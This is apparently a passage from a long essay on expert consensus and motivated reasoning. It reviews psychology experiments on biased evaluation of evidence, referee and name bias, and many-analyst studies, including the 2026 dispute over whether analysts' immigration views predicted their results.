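Two other assumptions cause more trouble in practice. One is that errors are equally likely to fall above or below the truth. If all the experts share a bias toward guessing too high, their average will be too high by the amount of that bias, which $n_{\text{eff}}$ does not measure. The other is that the estimates are numbers. For yes-or-no judgements, the formula still describes how much the share of "yes" answers would vary, but it doesn't give the probability that the majority is wrong.

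Because $r$ is the correlation between the experts' errors, high agreement alone does not show that it is high. Geologists agree about nearly everything in a first-year textbook, mostly because it is true. Estimating $r$ requires a batch of questions that the experts answered before anyone knew the answers, so that one can check whether they tended to be wrong together. For a single contested question with no answer yet, $r$ is a guess. The formula still shows how much the result depends on that guess, since raising $r$ from 0.01 to 0.2 makes a hundred experts equivalent to fewer than five independent opinions instead of about 50.

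### What such a model can prove

Simulations show that honest scientists who share all their data and want the same thing can still fail to agree, and that a community can reach a wrong consensus without any bias. One clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, even if the doctors in the models are unrealistic.

Claiming that the same process could well occur in a real community requires more evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues call this a "how-potentially" claim, and think it deserves attention when the effect survives changes to the model or when there is good reason to believe the real community meets the model's conditions. By that standard, Zollman's advice about sparse networks is poorly supported. The claim that conformity does harm is better supported, since the harm appeared across nearly all of the settings that Weatherall and O'Connor tried. Weatherall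 and colleagues have less to prove than the others, because internal documents already show that the tobacco industry used the strategy they modeled, and they only have to show that it could have worked.

No model of this sort can establish how a particular consensus came about. The doctors of the 1840s who refused to wash their hands, despite Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence that it saved mothers from childbed fever, may have been conforming. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that they may instead have found his theory too implausible for his data to change their minds, or have thought him a quack and discounted his reports. Nobody knows the values of $k$ or $m$ for Viennese obstetrics, and all three explanations fit what happened, though each calls for a different remedy.

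Laboratory experiments show the same ambiguity. In a 2018 experiment on cascades, Sebastian Berger and colleagues found that people copied earlier choices more often when they shared a social identity with those who had made them. A person following Bayes' theorem would copy only because earlier choices carry information, so Weatherall and O'Connor suspect that some of the copying was conformity. It was hard to distinguish conformity from learning from others' choices, even though the experimenters controlled the order of choices and the signals.

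## Experiments on how experts judge evidence

People may reject a study because they dislike its conclusion or because they have good reason to doubt it, and the two are hard to tell apart. Psychologists have tried to separate them by varying what people want to be true while keeping everything else as similar as possible. They have mostly tested students and paid online participants. Fewer experiments have tested scientists, judges and journal referees, but these are more relevant to expert consensus.

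### Changing what people want to be true

The Wason selection task is a logic puzzle that about 80% of people get wrong. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is the E and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. People tend to pick the 4, which can't break it, and overlook the 7.

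Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, gave 44 Cornell students a version of the task about early death. A questionnaire sorted the students into people with strong, changeable emotions and people without. The experimenter then described a hypothesis that everyone of one type in a sample of monks and rabbis had died early, and asked the students to choose the two cards that would test it. Of the 24 students whose own type was hypothesized to die early, 11 (46%) chose correctly, compared with 2 of the other 20 (10%). Picking two cards at random would be correct 17% of the time.

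In a second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "all women are bad drivers". Of the 31 students whose own group was insulted, 52% solved the puzzle, compared with 16% of the other students. Students who tested a flattering stereotype about their own group did no better than the rest, so knowing the group well does not explain the result.

People in these experiments reasoned better when they wanted a claim to be false, because they looked for counterexamples. Dawson and her colleagues describe people as asking "Can I believe this?" of a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" of one they dislike. Experts who want a theory to be false may therefore find real flaws in it. Their bias is that they don't look as hard for flaws in the theories they prefer.

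Both samples were small, and the stereotype result has another possible explanation, since a woman who drives well has a reason besides pride to expect an exception to the rule. The experiment on early death is less open to this objection, because the type that the hypothesis linked to early death was chosen at random. A later study, *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along*, used a variant of the task just before and after the 2012 US presidential election. It found a more complicated pattern that depended on the participants' ideology, the candidate the claim favoured and the timing of the test.

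Celniker and Ditto (2024) report four experiments with a total of 4,010 participants in *Of preferences and priors*. They described the method of a politically charged study to participants and had them rate its quality, half of them before learning the result and half afterwards. The result can't influence people who don't know it, so the ratings given beforehand serve as a benchmark.

*Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) describes one of these experiments in detail. In it, 466 people read about a study comparing murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring American states. One state in each pair had the death penalty, and in eight of the ten pairs that state had the lower murder rate. Participants judged, for example, whether ten pairs were enough and whether the murder rate was a good measure of violent crime. Among those who rated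 the study without knowing its result, support for the death penalty made no difference to the rating. Among those who knew the result, each extra point of support went with a rating 0.26 points higher, with both measured on seven-point scales. The firmest supporters' ratings were therefore about 1.6 points higher than the firmest opponents'.

People who were not strong supporters of the death penalty rated the study lower when they knew its result, which produced the gap between blind and informed ratings. Strong supporters gave it about the same rating either way. The pattern was similar but about half as strong in a parallel experiment with 463 people, which used a study in which trigger warnings failed to reduce anxiety.

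Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, assigned the motive at random in two experiments with 1,411 American adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, they gave participants a sham personality test and then assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants judged whether statements were true, such as the claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. The researchers measured how well participants distinguished true statements from false ones and, separately, how readily they accepted statements as true. Participants accepted statements that flattered their own team more readily than statements that flattered the other team.

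Members of Team Spain had no more prior knowledge of Spain than anyone else, so differences in knowledge can't explain this. But some participants may have marked a flattering statement as true to show support for their team, without believing it.

### Telling a motive from a prior

Random assignment matters because people with different priors can respond differently to the same evidence even when they don't prefer a particular conclusion. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argue that research on climate opinion seldom rules this out. A Republican who dismisses a report by climate scientists may be protecting a belief he likes, or he may be trying to get the right answer but trust climate scientists less than a Democrat does. Both explanations predict the same response, which Druckman and McGrath call the observational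 equivalence problem.

In an example with invented numbers, Ana thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true and Ben thinks it is 10% likely. A new study supports the claim. Before seeing the result, both thought the study was equally likely to be sound, and so give the right answer 90% of the time, or to have a hidden flaw that made its answer a coin flip. The study therefore had a 70% chance of supporting the claim if the claim is true ($0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5$) and a 30% chance if it is false. Both should multiply their odds by 7/3, which takes Ana from 90% to 95% and Ben from 10% to 21%.

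The result also tells them something about the study. Because they began with even odds that it was sound, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{result}) = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{sound}) + 0.5}$$

For Ana, the chance that a sound study would support the claim is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. For Ben, it is $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. Ana should now be 62% confident that the study is sound, and Ben only 26%. Each thinks better of research that agrees with them. People usually cite this pattern as evidence of bias, but here it arises even though both have reasoned correctly.

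A third reader, Cleo, would give the claim even odds on the evidence alone, but she wants it to be false and divides her odds by nine whatever she reads. Before the study she says 10%. After it, the evidence alone would take her to odds of 7 to 3, but she divides these by nine to get 7 to 27 and says 21%. Both answers are the same as Ben's. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, proved a general result of this kind. In a natural model of people who care both about accuracy and about reaching a particular conclusion, every motivated reasoner has an unmotivated counterpart with a different prior who holds the same beliefs after any evidence. If people reason as in that model, tracking how two camps respond to evidence cannot show which of them is motivated, even over many rounds.

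Druckman and McGrath conclude that motivated reasoning is hard to identify, not that it is rare. They add that the right explanation matters for changing people's minds. Someone who doubts the source may need evidence that meets their standards, while someone who dislikes the conclusion may find fault with any evidence until their motive changes.

### Designs that get around the problem

One solution is to assign the motive at random, as with Team Spain and Team Greece. Another is to give people information that has only one correct response. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes an experiment of this type by the economist Michael Thaler. Participants guessed the answer to a factual question, choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the truth was higher,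 or lower, than their guess, and judged whether the message was reliable. Since they considered both messages equally likely to be right, they had no reason to trust one more than the other. They still trusted messages more when the given direction was the one they preferred.

Little and Nunnari instead varied the order of information. Someone who follows Bayes' theorem ends up with the same belief whichever of two facts she learns first. But a fact that gives people a motive should influence them more when they learn it before the evidence, because it can then affect how they read the evidence. In their first experiment, the fact was which party's politicians tended to endorse a ballot proposition. Participants found reasons more persuasive when they fitted their own views or their party's endorsement, much as in earlier research. But the order made no difference to their final opinions,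 so the experiment provided no evidence that partisanship had distorted how they read the reasons.

In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. People assigned to argue for it were more likely to say they would vote for it than those assigned to argue against it, by about 7% if they learned their side only after reading the evidence and by nearly 12% if they knew it from the start. The order of facts can affect beliefs for other reasons, such as memory, but these would probably have shown up in the first experiment too. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, likewise found that partisans accept unwelcome evidence more easily when nothing has provoked hostility towards the other side.

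Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than voters because they spend more time arguing. Scientists who have defended a theory in print for years may be more like the participants who had to argue than the ones who only had to evaluate, although neither experiment tested scientists.

Blinding solves only part of the problem. Once Ben has seen the result, he has a legitimate reason to suspect a hidden flaw. Celniker argues that a result shouldn't affect judgements of a study's visible features, because whether ten pairs of states are enough doesn't depend on how the murder rates turned out. This is convincing for questions about sample size, but Celniker averaged the answers to those with answers to broader questions, including how valid the results would be. Some of the difference he found could therefore be reasonable inference.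 Preferences and prior beliefs each predicted part of the bias in his experiments, so he doesn't attribute all of it to what people wanted.

### Whether expertise protects

In 1993 Jonathan Koehler ran one experiment with advanced science students and another with practising scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both groups gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with their own views. The difference was larger for broad judgements, such as a study's overall quality, than for specific ones, such as whether its randomisation was adequate.

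Koehler acknowledged that a Bayesian could defend this pattern. An inference like Ben's applies most to broad judgements, because hidden flaws affect a study's overall quality but not the visible parts of its method. Koehler's experiments are good evidence that scientific training does not stop people from favouring research that agrees with their views, but much weaker evidence that scientists do so because of what they want to be true.

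Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, asks whether a finding should count for more when it contradicts what its author has long argued. It can, if researchers' expectations affect what they report. Suppose that a theory's supporter would report favourable results 90% of the time if the theory were true and 60% of the time if it were false, while a critic would do so 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. A reader who initially gives the theory a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 60% if the supporter reports favourable results, and to 86% if the critic does. However, if the supporter and the critic are equally likely to report what they find, the author's views should make no difference.

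ESP researchers have tried to reduce this uncertainty by fixing the method and recording their own beliefs in advance. In Daryl Bem's 2011 experiment, 100 people guessed which of two curtains on a screen would turn out to hide an erotic picture, and they were right 53.1% of the time. Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues repeated the experiment in ten laboratories with 2,115 participants, and also measured how strongly the main investigators believed in the paranormal. Across 37,836 guesses, participants were right 49.89% of the time, about the 50% expected by chance. The project was a registered report, which a journal accepts before anyone knows the results, so its referees were in much the same position as Celniker's blind raters.

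The best evidence that expertise can protect against motivated reasoning comes from law. In 2016 the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues gave problems in interpreting statutes to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one problem, participants had to decide whether defendants who had left water containers in the desert had littered. Some read that the containers were for migrants crossing the border, and others that they were for workers building a border fence. The answers of the public and the law students depended on their politics, but those of the judges and lawyers did not, even though the judges were as divided as the public on issues such as climate change.

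In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan (2016) attributes this to professional judgement, meaning habits of attention acquired through long practice on one kind of problem. He does not expect these habits to work reliably outside the expert's own field. A judge may read a statute impartially and still reason about climate science like any other partisan. Kahan notes that in surveys, scientists' politics correlate somewhat with their views on disputed risks, but less strongly than the public's do. He adds that nearly all of these surveys covered subjects outside the scientists' own specialism.

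The result for judges is encouraging, but it covers only one profession and one kind of motive. Scientists may have less practice at setting aside their attachment to a theory they helped build than judges have at setting aside sympathy for the parties. A geologist's reputation may also depend more on her theory than a judge's does on a ruling about whether water containers are litter.

Other research suggested that skill makes motivated reasoning worse. In 2013 Kahan and colleagues showed people data on whether gun control reduced crime. Participants who were good with numbers read the data more accurately than others when the correct reading suited their politics, but were more likely than others to reject that reading when it did not. Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy. It fits Kunda's suspicion that better reasoners can build a better case for the conclusion they already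 want.

Later work has given this claim little support. McKenna and Dunning (2024) also used data on gun control, in three studies with 2,799 participants. In the first two, people got the right answer more often when it matched their politics, but McKenna and Dunning explained this by something other than motivated numeracy. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Ben Tappin and colleagues compared people's final beliefs with those required by Bayes' theorem. Analytic thinkers came closer to the correct beliefs, and there was little sign that their skill magnified political bias. A 2023 study by Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample.

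Studies have repeatedly found partisan differences in how people read data, but the claim that clever people are more biased has not held up well. Being good with numbers is also a poor proxy for expertise in a subject, so the studies of judges and ESP researchers are more informative about experts than any of the numeracy studies.

Money may also affect bias. In the experiment Kahan regards as the strongest on this point, Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood found that paying people for correct answers reduced the political bias of the most numerate participants. Some researchers conclude that much of the bias in unpaid experiments was insincere. Kahan replies that unpaid experiments are closer to politics, where an ordinary voter gains nothing by being right about gun control but can lose friends by disagreeing with them. Experts may be in either position. An engineer whose bridge falls down suffers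 for the mistake, but someone who makes a wrong prediction about the next century probably won't.

### Referees and famous names

Bias among referees can affect a whole field because referees influence what the rest of the field reads. In 1975 Stephen Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists nearly identical manuscripts comparing the mental health of student protesters with that of other students. The more liberal referees rated the manuscript more highly when it reported that the protesters were healthier. Less liberal referees showed no clear bias in the opposite direction.

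In 1977, Michael Mahoney tested 75 referees for a behavioural psychology journal. He sent them manuscripts that described the same method but reported results that either supported or contradicted the view he expected them to hold. The referees rated the method much more highly when the results supported that view. Those who received the unwelcome results were also more likely to notice an accidental error in the manuscript, much as Dawson's students found the right card when they disliked the rule. Referees who read the same version also disagreed a good deal with each other, so a manuscript's reception depended partly on who happened to review it.

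Henning Finseraas and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on Norwegian researchers. They described a fictitious study of relations between ethnic majorities and minorities and varied only its conclusion. Some participants read that contact between the groups improves relations, others that it leads to conflict. Those who read that contact improves relations, the more left-liberal conclusion, rated the study's design more favourably. Ratings did not differ in this way for a study on a topic without political associations, which counts against the idea that researchers respond to any change in a conclusion.

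The problem of priors partly affects these three experiments too. A referee who has read fifty studies showing that contact helps can reasonably suspect the fifty-first if it shows the opposite. But if every referee reasons this way, the literature becomes misleading. If referees accept 60% of the papers that agree with the prevailing view and 30% of those that disagree, and researchers submit equal numbers of each, two-thirds of the published papers will support the prevailing view. Later referees may form their priors from that literature without knowing what earlier referees rejected.

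Referees also respond to who wrote a paper. In 2022 Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague, and showed each reviewer one author's name or neither. Of the reviewers who saw the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the junior author's. At these rates, a paper that had to avoid a rejection from each of two independent referees would survive 59% of the time under the laureate's name and 12% of the time under his colleague's.

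A reviewer with little time could defend some of this as deference to a laureate, whose past work is evidence about his new work. But the reviewers' job was to assess the paper itself, which they had in front of them. Readers who then treat publication as a sign of quality independent of the author's reputation count that reputation twice.

Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang found that the name attached to a statement also affects whether economists agree with it. They showed 2,425 economists in 19 countries statements by prominent economists and randomly varied the name attached. Agreement fell when they replaced a mainstream economist's name with a less mainstream economist's or removed the name. About 82% of the participants had said that one should judge a statement only by its content. Javdani and Chang argue that their results do not fit unbiased updating. That conclusion, unlike the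 measured drop in agreement, depends on their model of how much an economist should learn from a name.

### Groups that see each other's estimates

Experts rarely judge evidence alone, and experimenters disagree about what happens when people see each other's answers. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about subjects such as geography and crime. The students answered each question five times, and some saw other people's estimates between rounds. Those students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate.

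Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) got a more hopeful result with 1,360 participants. When everyone had equal influence, the group's average estimate became more accurate after people saw their contacts' estimates. People whose first guess was far off tended to revise it more than people whose guess was close. When everyone could see the estimate of one central person, the group moved towards that estimate, and its average became more accurate only if that was the right direction.

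An example shows why both results are possible. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 100, 110 and 180, for an average of 130. If each of them moves halfway towards the average, the spread halves and the average stays at 130. If instead the first person doesn't move, the second moves a quarter of the way and the third moves three-quarters, the new guesses are 100, 115 and 142.5, and the average falls to about 119. The average is now more accurate because the person with the worst guess moved the most.

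Someone who sees only the final estimates cannot tell which of these happened. For expert groups, it matters whether the people who hold firm are the ones who know most. This is more likely on factual questions, since someone who has looked up the population of Switzerland has a good reason not to change their estimate. On a question that nobody can check, the person who holds firm may only be more stubborn or more senior. Groups that want to know how much independent information they have should therefore record everyone's estimate before the discussion.

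### Short tasks and long careers

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, while a scientist may spend thirty years on one question. Experts may therefore judge evidence better or worse in their own work than they did in the experiments.

These experiments may give too pessimistic a picture because participants could do little except give an opinion. A scientist who doubts a result can ask for the data or run another experiment, and her rivals can do the same with her results. Dawson and her colleagues report that people who are reluctant to accept a claim usually accept it if the evidence survives careful scrutiny. If that holds for scientists, motivated reasoning would often delay agreement on a true claim without preventing it, at least in fields where strong evidence is available.

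They may also be too optimistic, because the motives were weak. Nobody's career depended on Team Spain, and Little and Nunnari's participants had only just learned which side they were on. A scientist's students, grants and public reputation may all depend on the same theory. She also chooses which experiments to run and how to analyse them, so her preferences can influence many decisions rather than a single rating. Small biases in these decisions could add up if they all favour the same conclusion, or partly cancel if colleagues with other preferences do some of the work.

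The size of a laboratory effect does not show how large the effect is across a field. For example, Celniker's 0.26 points per step of support does not give the probability that criminologists are wrong about the death penalty. Experiments on referees are closer to real practice, because writing a review is also a short task in real life, and Huber's reviewers were assessing a real paper. But an author can submit a rejected manuscript elsewhere, so these experiments measure the bias in one decision, not how much of it remains after several journals have reviewed the paper.

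## Studies in which many teams analyse the same data

Experiments on referees show how researchers judge finished work, but researchers' preferences could also influence the hundreds of small decisions about data and methods they make while producing it. This influence is hard to see in ordinary publications, because two studies that disagree usually differ in their data and exact question as well as in their authors. In a many-analyst study, the organisers give independent teams the same data and hypothesis, so any disagreement in the results has to come from what the teams did. If the organisers also ask the analysts in advance about their beliefs and policy preferences, they can check whether the results are related to the answers.

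Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues published the first study of this kind in 2018. Twenty-nine teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not, and neither the analysts' prior beliefs nor their expertise explained much of the variation in their results. In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (2021), Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the data and attributed most of the variation to an unclear research question. The question could mean, for example, whether darker-skinned players get more red cards overall or whether they get more for the same fouls.

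### Immigration and support for the welfare state

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test whether more immigration reduces public support for government social policies. The 161 researchers, mostly sociologists and political scientists, used an international survey that asked people in 31 countries whether the government should provide things such as jobs, health care and housing. They could measure immigration as immigrants' share of the population (the stock) or as the change in that share (the flow). Each team first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then designed the test it thought best and submitted its plan before running it. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

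Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 usable estimates, and no two teams got the same set of numbers. With each team given equal weight, about a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for stock and flow, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these (61%), supported it in 23 (26%), and judged it untestable with these data in 12 (13%).

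The teams could change their models and conclusions after seeing everyone else's results, but none did. In the simulations of scientists who share data, seeing other people's results usually brings a group closer to agreement. However, the real teams had little to gain from redoing finished work, and some members may have changed their minds without resubmitting.

Breznau and colleagues expected to explain much of the spread because they had recorded each step of every team's work. They tested 107 variables, from the choice of survey question to the analysts' statistical skill, attitudes to immigration and belief in the hypothesis. Design decisions explained 2.6% of the variation in the estimates and researchers' characteristics at most 1.2%. About 95% remained unexplained. The teams also differed in how they interpreted their own results. According to *Reply to Mathur et al*, a response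 to critics of the study, the share of a team's estimates that were statistically significant was the best predictor of its conclusion, but explained only 25% of the variation in conclusions.

### Whether the analysts' politics mattered

In January 2026, Borjas and Breznau's *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* reversed part of this finding. They reanalysed the 1,253 estimates from 158 researchers in 71 teams and reported that a team's views on immigration did predict its results. Nate Breznau had led the original study and, according to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*, at first doubted the correlation, so his change of mind deserves some extra weight.

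Before the analysis, the organisers asked each researcher whether their country should make its immigration laws tougher or relax them, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (relaxed). Nearly half answered 5 or 6, fewer than 8% answered 1 or 2, and nobody answered 0. Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half of its members answered 5 or 6. They called a team anti-immigration if at least one member answered 1 or 2 and no more than half answered 5 or 6. They called the remaining teams moderate.

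| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Estimates | 134 | 544 | 575 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Difference from moderate teams, after controls | −0.057 | – | 0.027 |
| Average score for research design (standardised) | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The raw gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was small. At 0.033, it was about a quarter of the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates (−0.071 to 0.052). Borjas and Breznau then controlled for team size, statistical skill, experience with the topic and academic discipline, which raised the gap to 0.085 (standard error 0.031, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.15).

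The groups differed more in their extreme results. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 12% were both significantly negative and in the lowest tenth of all estimates, compared with 3% of the pro-immigration teams' estimates. But each percentage represents only about 16 estimates, and a single team could submit dozens.

The scores in the last row came from other participants, who rated short descriptions of each model without knowing which team had built it or what results it produced. Moderate teams received the highest scores. Borjas and Breznau suggest that ideology may lower the quality of research, but they acknowledge that the raters may simply have preferred conventional methods.

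The *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026) report a correlation of only −0.08 between researchers' views on immigration policy and their belief in the hypothesis. Adding that belief to the regression barely changed the gap. If the finding is right, it therefore reflects motivated reasoning (wanting a result) more than confirmation bias (expecting one). Confirmation bias also fits the overall verdict badly. Beforehand, 55% of the researchers expected immigration to reduce support somewhat and 37% expected no effect, yet most of the conclusions rejected the hypothesis. Having to reproduce a null result first may have pushed some teams towards rejecting it.

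Borjas and Breznau argue that the 2022 paper missed the effect of ideology because it controlled for too much. Write $I$ for a team's ideology, $D$ for the design of its analysis and $Y$ for its result, and suppose that ideology affects the result only through the design:

$$D = aI + u, \qquad Y = bD + v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are noise. One extra unit of ideology then changes the result by $ab$ on average. But a regression of $Y$ on both $I$ and $D$ compares teams that chose the same design. Ideology makes no difference among those teams, so its coefficient is zero, however large $ab$ is. For the same reason, a study that compared smokers only with non-smokers whose lungs were equally damaged would miss much of the harm of smoking.

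Borjas and Breznau trace most of the effect to five decisions, such as whether to combine the survey questions into one score, whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow, and whether to include every available country. The teams combined these decisions in 58 ways. For each combination, Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates from all the models that used it. These averages alone gave a gap of 0.058 between pro- and anti-immigration teams, or 68% of the full gap. Some of that 68% is automatic, because when only one team used a combination, the average is just that team's own result.

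The statistical argument is correct, but it explains only part of the disagreement between the two papers. Breznau and colleagues had also calculated the correlation between teams' attitudes and their average results without holding any design choices fixed, and found nothing significant. In the supplement to the 2026 paper, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams is also not significant without controls (0.05, with a standard error of 0.03). It becomes significant when Borjas and Breznau control for discipline.

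### Controlling for discipline

*Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) reproduces these numbers but concludes that the link is a statistical artefact. Much of its criticism concerns the control for discipline.

A control variable can reveal a link that a simple comparison hides. In an invented example, four teams of economists and four teams of psychologists analyse the same data. The economists' methods produce an estimate of 0.10 if the team is anti-immigration and 0.15 if it is pro-immigration. The psychologists' methods produce 0 and 0.05. Within each discipline, pro-immigration teams therefore report results 0.05 higher. But three of the four economics teams are anti-immigration, and three of the four psychology teams are pro-immigration. The averages are

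$$\text{anti: } \frac{3 \times 0.10 + 0}{4} = 0.075, \qquad \text{pro: } \frac{0.15 + 3 \times 0.05}{4} = 0.075$$

so the raw data show no link at all. Statisticians call this suppression. Comparing teams only within their own discipline recovers the gap of 0.05.

A control can also produce a significant link by accident, and a researcher with many possible controls has many chances to find one that does. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's warning that suppression is rare and often means that a model is wrong, unless there is a theoretical reason to expect it. Borjas and Breznau have a reason to control for discipline, since it affects how researchers work and perhaps also their politics, but this doesn't explain why leaving it out would hide the effect of ideology instead of exaggerating it. Discipline would hide the effect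 only if pro-immigration teams came mostly from disciplines whose methods give lower estimates, as in the example.

Auspurg and Brüderl's most specific charge is that Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines effectively excluded four teams with 80 estimates that contradicted the ideology hypothesis. The categories recorded the lead author's discipline and also several mixtures of disciplines within a team. A regression that controls for discipline gives each category its own baseline and estimates the effect of ideology from differences within categories, so a team that is alone in its category does not affect the estimate. If a ninth team joined the example and was the only one from law, the regression would set the baseline for law at that team's result, leaving no difference to measure. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the categories so that the four teams counted, the effect of ideology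 was no longer significant.

They also object that Borjas and Breznau changed the outcome variable and the weighting used in the 2022 paper, and report that restoring the earlier choices also makes the effect indistinguishable from zero. The 2022 paper does express its estimates in standard deviations, while Borjas and Breznau describe theirs as the change in the probability of supporting social programmes for each percentage point added to the immigrant share. Taken literally and extrapolated linearly, the estimate at the 10th percentile would mean that a rise in the immigrant share from 10% to 20% cuts public support from about 80% to about 9%. That is hard to believe, so on this reading some of the extreme estimates, which strongly affect the gap, are probably wrong.

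Borjas and Breznau estimated 883 alternative models and found a significant effect in 88% of them, using the lenient threshold of $p < 0.10$. Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84, and *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that 81 showed no significant effect. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. Neither share is the probability that the effect exists, because the models all use the same 71 teams and are far from independent. Each side also decided which alternatives to count. Borjas and Breznau combined the choices in their own tables, while Auspurg and Brüderl built their models to avoid the choices they objected to.

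Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the critics have found nothing that warrants a correction and that the claim of a coding error is false. Both the comment and the reply appeared as discussion papers of the Institute for Replication, an organisation that checks published research, not in a refereed journal.

Whether the conclusion should depend on four teams matters more than whether the coding was an error. Checks in the supplement give the conclusion some support. When Borjas and Breznau record only the lead author's discipline and keep their other controls, the gap is 0.068 with a standard error of 0.028, which is still significant. This coding uses only a few categories, though even one of those could contain a single team. Another check uses all 28 combinations of disciplines and gives 0.080, but this is less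 reassuring because 71 teams across 28 categories average only 2.5 per category, and probably more categories contain a single team than before. The most reasonable conclusion is that the data suggest an effect under some defensible choices but not others.

In a preprint of their reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) also suggest that the critics may be biased, because Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile. If half of all studies were robust and the critics had picked theirs at random, ten failures in a row would happen about once in a thousand times. But people who write critical comments tend to choose papers that already look doubtful, so this record could come from careful critics as well as from careless ones who always find fault. It is therefore weak evidence about the 2026 paper, and examining how the four teams enter the regression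 is a much better test.

### What 71 teams can show

A non-significant result in such a small sample is weak evidence that researchers' politics make no difference. With a standard error of 0.031, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least 0.087, slightly more than Borjas and Breznau reported. If the true gap were 0.04, the study would detect it about one time in four, and only when chance raised the estimate to at least 0.061. A significant estimate from this sample would therefore probably exaggerate a real effect, and a reanalysis could easily miss the effect. Borjas and Breznau call their evidence exploratory. They note that only nine teams counted as anti-immigration and that some researchers may have hidden such views because the organisers could see their answers.

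The study also left out several ways politics could affect research. The teams couldn't choose their question and started from the same survey data, and no career depended on the result. Ideology was not randomly assigned, unlike membership of Team Spain in the experiment on flattering statements. It is also unclear which result a supporter of immigration should want. Borjas and Breznau treat a positive effect as good news about social cohesion, but a reader commenting on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for the welfare state.

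For a consensus, the average across a field matters more than the distance between its extremes. Suppose that Borjas and Breznau's adjusted figures are exactly right. Compared with a field made up entirely of moderates, the 71 teams' average would then be too high by

$$\frac{31 \times 0.027 - 9 \times 0.057}{71} \approx 0.005$$

because the two camps partly cancel. Without the nine anti-immigration teams, the figure would be about 0.014, and if every team were pro-immigration it would be 0.027. A field with few dissenters therefore has more to fear from a bias of this kind than a divided one, even if each researcher is only slightly biased.

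All accounts agree that most of the differences between teams are unrelated to ideology. In Borjas and Breznau's main regression, ideology and all the controls together explain only 7% of the variation. If the remaining differences are independent of one another, averaging the results of many teams would remove most of them, but it would not remove a bias that the teams share. Most published studies come from a single team, however, so a reader of one paper on immigration and the welfare state may be unable to tell whether another competent team would have reported the opposite.

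### When the teams agree

Many-analyst studies can also end in near-unanimity. Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and colleagues (2022) asked 120 teams whether religious people report higher well-being, using a new survey of 10,535 people in 24 countries. All but three teams found a positive relation with an interval that excluded zero. The typical estimate was small, with people who were one standard deviation more religious reporting well-being about 0.12 standard deviations higher. The share of teams that thought the hypothesis likely to be true rose from 73.8% before the analysis to 95.2% afterwards.

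Even among the teams that had not thought the hypothesis likely, most came to accept it, as one would expect if the data persuaded them rather than their expectations. The immigration study also shows that analysts don't always confirm the majority's expectation.

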